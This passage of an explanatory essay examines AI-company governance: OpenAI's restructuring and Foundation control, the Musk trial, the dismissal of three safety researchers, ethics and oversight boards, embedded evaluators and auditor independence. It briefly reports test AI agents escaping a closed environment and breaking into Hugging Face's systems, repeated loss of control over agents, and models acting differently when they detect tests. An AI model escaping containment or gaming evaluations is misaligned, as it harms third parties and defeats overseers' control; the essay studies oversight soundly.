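If the Foundation decided to give up control, the attorney general could not veto the decision but would have three weeks' notice to review it and, if necessary, go to court. The agreement also commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, with some exceptions, so Bonta was protecting the state's economy as well as the charity's mission.

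### How much control survived

OpenAI says the nonprofit "remains in control" of the company and now has a direct path to major resources (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the 2024 plan.

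The critics' best argument is that, at the time of the settlement, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said that the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". But a director who has approved a product as good for the company may find it awkward to then block it on behalf of the Foundation. The warrant adds to the problem because it rewards the Foundation if the company grows very rapidly, while the Foundation's safety committee may need to slow the company down.

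A year later little had changed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, counts two of 11 directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed the second, Paul Christiano, in September, about six weeks before the deadline. He had led AI safety at the US government's testing centre and has more relevant expertise than most directors. The assessment also lists business ties that could affect directors' judgement. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo personally held shares.

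The assessment is less reliable on the safety committee, because it wrongly claims that the California agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The agreement obliges OpenAI Group to supply the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, but it does not set a staffing level for the committee. A few part-time directors could comply with it and still be unable to examine a frontier model.

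The Foundation therefore kept the legal power to stop a dangerous release, but lost its broader authority to put the mission ahead of profit. It could now prevent the business from commercialising AGI only on safety grounds or by replacing the business's directors. The committee is not known to have overruled management on whether to release a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would. The Foundation's control also may not restrain executives. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. If the directors are loyal to management, those rights can also protect management from shareholders.

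### Musk's trial and the planned stock listing

Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The evidence most damaging to OpenAI was a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman acknowledged that the company could not credibly claim commitment to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later (The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, as long as he controlled it.

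OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The ruling removed a serious threat to the restructuring, but it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable promise. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

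Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but warned that it "may be a while". The company was last valued at $852 billion, after raising $122 billion in March (Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*). In July it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

A public listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Class N shares let the Foundation control the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake. If it did, public shareholders would own a company controlled by a charity with no money invested in it. They might press the Foundation to give up the Class N shares, which its board is free to do. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's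 board, so largely the same people would be on both sides of that negotiation.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

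OpenAI said three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Financial Express), its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*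 (2026)). According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a critical article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. A company may dismiss staff who leak its secrets, but outsiders cannot check an accusation that OpenAI will not describe. The effect on oversight doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's motive, because the safety committee can halt a release only if someone tells it about the danger, and employees may now be less willing to do so. The three researchers addressed their letter of protest to the committee, among others, and OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly.

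Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand, but there was no reported threat of a mass departure like the one in 2023. Employees then were defending a chief executive whose return protected the value of their shares. Supporting three dismissed colleagues offered no such financial benefit and might have put their jobs at risk.

The attorneys general who had approved the restructuring also became more hostile. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents at the end of September, and by November Delaware had opened its own investigation (Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026)). On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards,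 admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the problem openly and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major laboratory faces (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)).

No court has tested these allegations. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which California could have used against OpenAI without the settlement. If the allegation of obstruction is true, the meetings and reports promised in 2025 did not give Bonta the information he needed.

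### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold special shares that let them elect some of its directors. The number of directors they can elect rises in stages to a majority.

Anthropic's trustees and the company's board can together change most of the trust's rules. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules and powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority increases as the trust gains power. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust did not give the size of these majorities. OpenAI's shareholders have no comparable right to take away the Foundation's Class N shares, but largely the same people run the Foundation and the company.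 Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management, but shareholders have more power over them.

Two of the five original trustees left within the first year, including Christiano, who went to the government's testing centre. By mid-2025 the trust had chosen two of Anthropic's five directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. There is no public sign that shareholders have tried to override it. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, a week before OpenAI announced its filing (Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*). A listing could bring in shareholders who care less about the trust's purpose.

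### Whether OpenAI's changes backfired

The board had the power to dismiss Altman and used it for its intended purpose in 2023, so the dismissal wasn't an attempt at capture. It still backfired on the directors by all four measures. They had to reverse the decision, they lost the support of nearly all the staff, three of the four lost their seats, and the board they left was weaker. The replacement of the directors was an open restructuring that succeeded and did Altman little harm. Staff and Microsoft wanted it, and nobody who opposed it could stop it.

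The restructuring that began in December 2024 met more effective resistance. The attorneys general partly blocked it, and OpenAI had to abandon its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost supporters it needed. Investors supplied $122 billion within five months of the settlement, and the company's most prominent critics were competitors, charities or people who had already left.

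The restructuring left the nonprofit much richer, with a narrower mandate and more formal reporting to the states. Most of its directors still help run the company they oversee. OpenAI got the ordinary shares and uncapped profits it wanted, and in return accepted conditions it probably would have avoided had it never proposed the change. OpenAI gained on balance, so the attempt did not backfire, but opposition made the result considerably better for the nonprofit than the original plan.

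Publicity mattered because it reached officials who could act on it. Jennings began her review after reading that OpenAI planned to convert, and she and Bonta could threaten to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The employees who had defeated the board in 2023 had more immediate power over the company, but most of them held shares and stood to gain from the new structure.

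## Company review boards and the new outside auditors

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. Most companies that invite outside scrutiny create a much weaker body. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* uses "ethics board" to mean any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The company usually writes such a board's rules, picks its first members and decides what to ask it.

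### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. They were to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product. One of them was Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

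The employees mainly objected to one member, but their protest ended the whole council. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it kept relying mainly on internal reviews. The protest embarrassed Google briefly and left it with less outside scrutiny than it had planned. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. An advisory council couldn't have prevented this change, though its members could have objected in public.

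Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, listened to its AI ethics board for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

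The board's opposition probably contributed to the pause, although many others had also criticised the drones. But the members who resigned could not use that form of protest again, and Axon was then free to choose new advisers. It set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the technology that the old board had advised against. Axon described the test as early research, not a product launch.

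### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave far more protection to its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. The board has 20 members and makes binding decisions on individual posts, according to the Oversight Board (2026). Meta must respond to its policy recommendations but does not have to adopt them. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* says that Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations, though that figure counts minor clarifications and major changes equally.

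In January 2025, without input from its Oversight Board, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. This broke no rule, because the board's decisions are binding only on individual posts and Meta chooses when to ask for advice on policy. A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates and fact-checkers urged the board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members had the same choice as Axon's advisers. Resigning would have drawn attention to the changes, but the members would have given up their power to overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts.

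The trust also protected the board's money less than it seemed to, because Meta could not take back what it had paid in but could stop adding to it. Citing people familiar with the matter, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying altogether. The board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

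About a month later, Meta committed another $13 million, less than a tenth of its 2022 contribution. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza writes that this secures the board's operations through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases to the board, consult it on broad policy questions and answer its recommendations publicly, though it could presumably have declined to do so.

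Platformer's sources attribute the cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressure, and nobody has shown that Meta was punishing the board for a ruling. But the members know that Meta will decide again in 2028, so they have a reason to consider how the company will react to their decisions. Finding other clients would make the board less dependent on Meta. In 2026 the board tested how 10 AI models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, handle requests for political criticism. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no company other than Meta has publicly shown interest in working with the board.

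The Oversight Board has been offering its experience to AI developers. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on her time as a board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Two weeks later, on 1 October, the board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Board members gave a more specific list in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published in Tech Policy Press: irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions.

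These features protect members who make unwelcome rulings, but they would not have given the board a say in January 2025, because Meta had kept the general rules outside the board's mandate. An AI company could do the same by letting a well-protected board judge individual complaints while management alone decides which models to release.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators are specialists, mostly at small nonprofits, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Until recently they worked mainly from outside, with whatever access developers gave them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

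Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is an association of 12 evaluation and research groups. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in some detail.

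| | What the forum asks for | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Several groups that no developer owns or governs and that do no other significant business with it | OpenAI chose the four groups and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings, and funding that would survive a critical report | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
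| Access | The same as senior employees who do similar work, with private conversations with staff | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's further requests |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redactions on a few stated grounds | The evaluators write the reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| Dismissal and retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding | Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months; disputes can go to the safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation |

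Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the model's raw reasoning, but it may not publish results about such models. This gap is serious because a model can cause harm before its release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test.

OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nobody in the programme can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said interviews with employees show evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that evaluators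 can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo may not publish what it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a similar rule would also have protected Boeing if a pilot had told an outsider about the failed simulator test. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined.

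These disclosure rights are the best part of the agreements because they raise the chance (q in the earlier condition) that outsiders notice when a developer narrows an evaluator's access. Transluce will also give its full report to the Foundation's safety committee.

The agreements leave OpenAI in control of what the evaluators examine. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, but OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one large training run. A second assessment is still under negotiation. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and no law compelled OpenAI to admit them.

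Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Goodfire may do excellent work, but the arrangement is closer to consulting than to an audit, and Zvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

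The Associated Press has reported that companies can limit evaluators' access or drop them. OpenAI's first agreements are so short that it may not need to end one early to drop an evaluator. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the terms. It could therefore lose that second assessment if its first report angers OpenAI, even though it takes no money from the company.

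### Who funds the evaluators

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members belong to one small network that grew on donations from effective altruism, a movement that directs charity towards causes such as preventing AI disasters. He gives examples of people who move between the groups. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another group, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

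Four evaluators from the same donor network are a weaker check than four with separate funding, because they may share blind spots and depend on the same few grants. This does not mean that the companies control them. Many of the donors are worried about AI, which might incline the groups they fund to exaggerate dangers. The open letter's remedy is to include different viewpoints and publish disagreements. Its signatories are more varied than the critique suggests, and include university professors, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League.

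Technical methods can solve part of the access problem without requiring either side to trust the other completely. In August 2026 AVERI, an auditing institute run by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see. Google did not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, though parts of the process still relied on Google. The public learned that the method worked, but AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score.

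### The White House accord and the state laws

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes that the companies and the administration had not settled who would fund these auditors, how much access they would have or who they would report to. In practice the company chooses its auditor and, because the accord has no legal force, can also replace one it dislikes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A single six-week pilot may therefore count towards both promises.

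Illinois now requires outside audits of frontier developers. Mandatory audits are a much weaker safeguard wherever a developer can choose and pay its auditor, because the developer can then replace a strict firm with a lenient one and still obey the law.

California legislators have tried to regulate the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which organisation. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against later lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would have reported annually to the legislature and the attorney general, who could have withdrawn its approval if, for example, it lost its independence from the industry. Under the 2025 version of another bill, AB 1405, a state agency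 would publish information about AI auditors in a public register and accept reports of misconduct. This would make an auditor's record easier to check, though a company could still hire a friendly auditor.

Congress could override such laws. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. The bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations. Wiblin thinks it would cancel most of the leading state laws in California, Illinois and New York. A federal audit requirement could make up for some of this. Without one, outside evaluation would again depend on promises that companies, including Anthropic, can withdraw.

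### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factories traditionally chose and paid directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

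They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers visited some factories soon after the auditor and measured the same chimneys and drains again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

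The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The engineers measured pollution there too, so the researchers could tell how honest those audits were.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. According to the audit reports, only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

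Pollution from factories under the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. A more honest report has limited value if the factory's owner can ignore it. In Gujarat the regulator could impose heavy penalties on extreme polluters, even cutting off their water or electricity, so those factories had a strong reason to pollute less once the readings became accurate.

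The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Auditors may have become honest mainly because they expected someone to check their work. The extra pay for accuracy was the only change the researchers could examine separately, because it began a year later. Gujarat later introduced random assignment of auditors across the state.

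AI auditors have a harder job than the pollution auditors in Gujarat. An engineer can recheck a chimney's emissions with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. If anything, the conflict of interest is also worse. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditing firms, while an AI auditor might have one of about five leading developers as its main client, and losing that client could ruin it.

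### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. An outcome could be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. The private regulator would decide how to achieve it. A bank regulator, for instance, could build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and audits its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than a public agency would. A regulator could hold licences in several countries at once.

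*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system of private regulation, much like SB 813. Developers who accept a private regulator's supervision would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Developers would join only if this protection were worth more to them than the cost of supervision, which gives legislators a reason to be careful about how much protection they offer.

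The main objection is that regulators competing for clients will be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument against the whole family of proposals. A simple condition shows when leniency pays:

p × V > d × F

Here p is how much a strict report raises the chance that the regulator loses its client, V is the value of that client's future fees, d is the chance that the government discovers a lenient report, and F is the penalty if it does.

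Suppose a developer's future business is worth $20 million to a private regulator, and a strict report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Strictness then costs the regulator $10 million on average. If the government has only a 5 percent chance of detecting leniency, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it, which is more than most auditing firms could pay. If the government repeats enough tests to detect leniency half the time, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough. If the developer cannot choose its regulator, a strict report adds almost nothing to the chance of losing the business, so even a modest penalty will do. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government that licenses private regulators still needs its own experts.

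Defenders of competition can reply that some developers want a strict regulator, because customers and insurers will trust its certificate. This works best when outsiders can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. Outsiders evidently could not do so in Gujarat's old system, since false reports were so common.

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. This is an improvement because an insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money, while an auditor earns the same fee either way. But insurers price losses they can trace and afford to cover. A company that goes bankrupt after a catastrophe cannot pay for all the damage, so its insurer would have too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

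A government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testing would be independent of the companies but not of the president, as the halt in the US testing centre's reports showed. Leicht's *Send Them In* proposes combining the two approaches, with the US government securing access for outside evaluators to investigate incidents and monitor safety practices. If the law also let those evaluators publish without the government's permission, neither a company nor a president acting alone could easily suppress a finding.

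### Making interference costly, or at least visible

Fixed terms protect an auditor only if the company does not control what happens when they end. OpenAI's evaluators have end dates, but these are not enough on their own, since any short contract has one. A single non-renewable term of several years would remove renewal as a reason to please the developer, but it would force experienced auditors to leave just as they had learned how a laboratory works. A cooling-off period would also help, since an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has the same motive as one who hopes for another contract. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

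Random assignment would need adjustment for AI because few groups can examine a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. A regulator could choose at random from the three or four groups qualified for a particular assessment and free of conflicts of interest. But if all of them depend on the same donors, choosing at random adds little independence.

Pooled fees could also solve that problem. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps based on how much it spends on computing, into a fund that pays the auditors. The levy has to be compulsory. Meta's trust for the Oversight Board was irrevocable, but the board still had to wait to hear whether Meta would pay for another few years.

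A duty to publish should include a deadline and a list of permitted reasons for redaction, such as security or customers' privacy. It should cover models that a company uses only internally, and any refusal to give the auditor access. The law would have to impose the duty directly on the auditor, because an auditor who merely has permission to publish can agree not to publish in exchange for better access.

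Public notice of any dismissal is the easiest of these protections to put in place. If a developer ended an audit early, declined to renew it or rejected a member of the team, it would have to announce this within days and give its reason, and the auditor could publish a reply. Nobody would have to prove that the developer acted in bad faith. The notice should also go directly to someone with the power to respond, who may otherwise learn of the dismissal only from the news, as Delaware's attorney general learned of OpenAI's restructuring.
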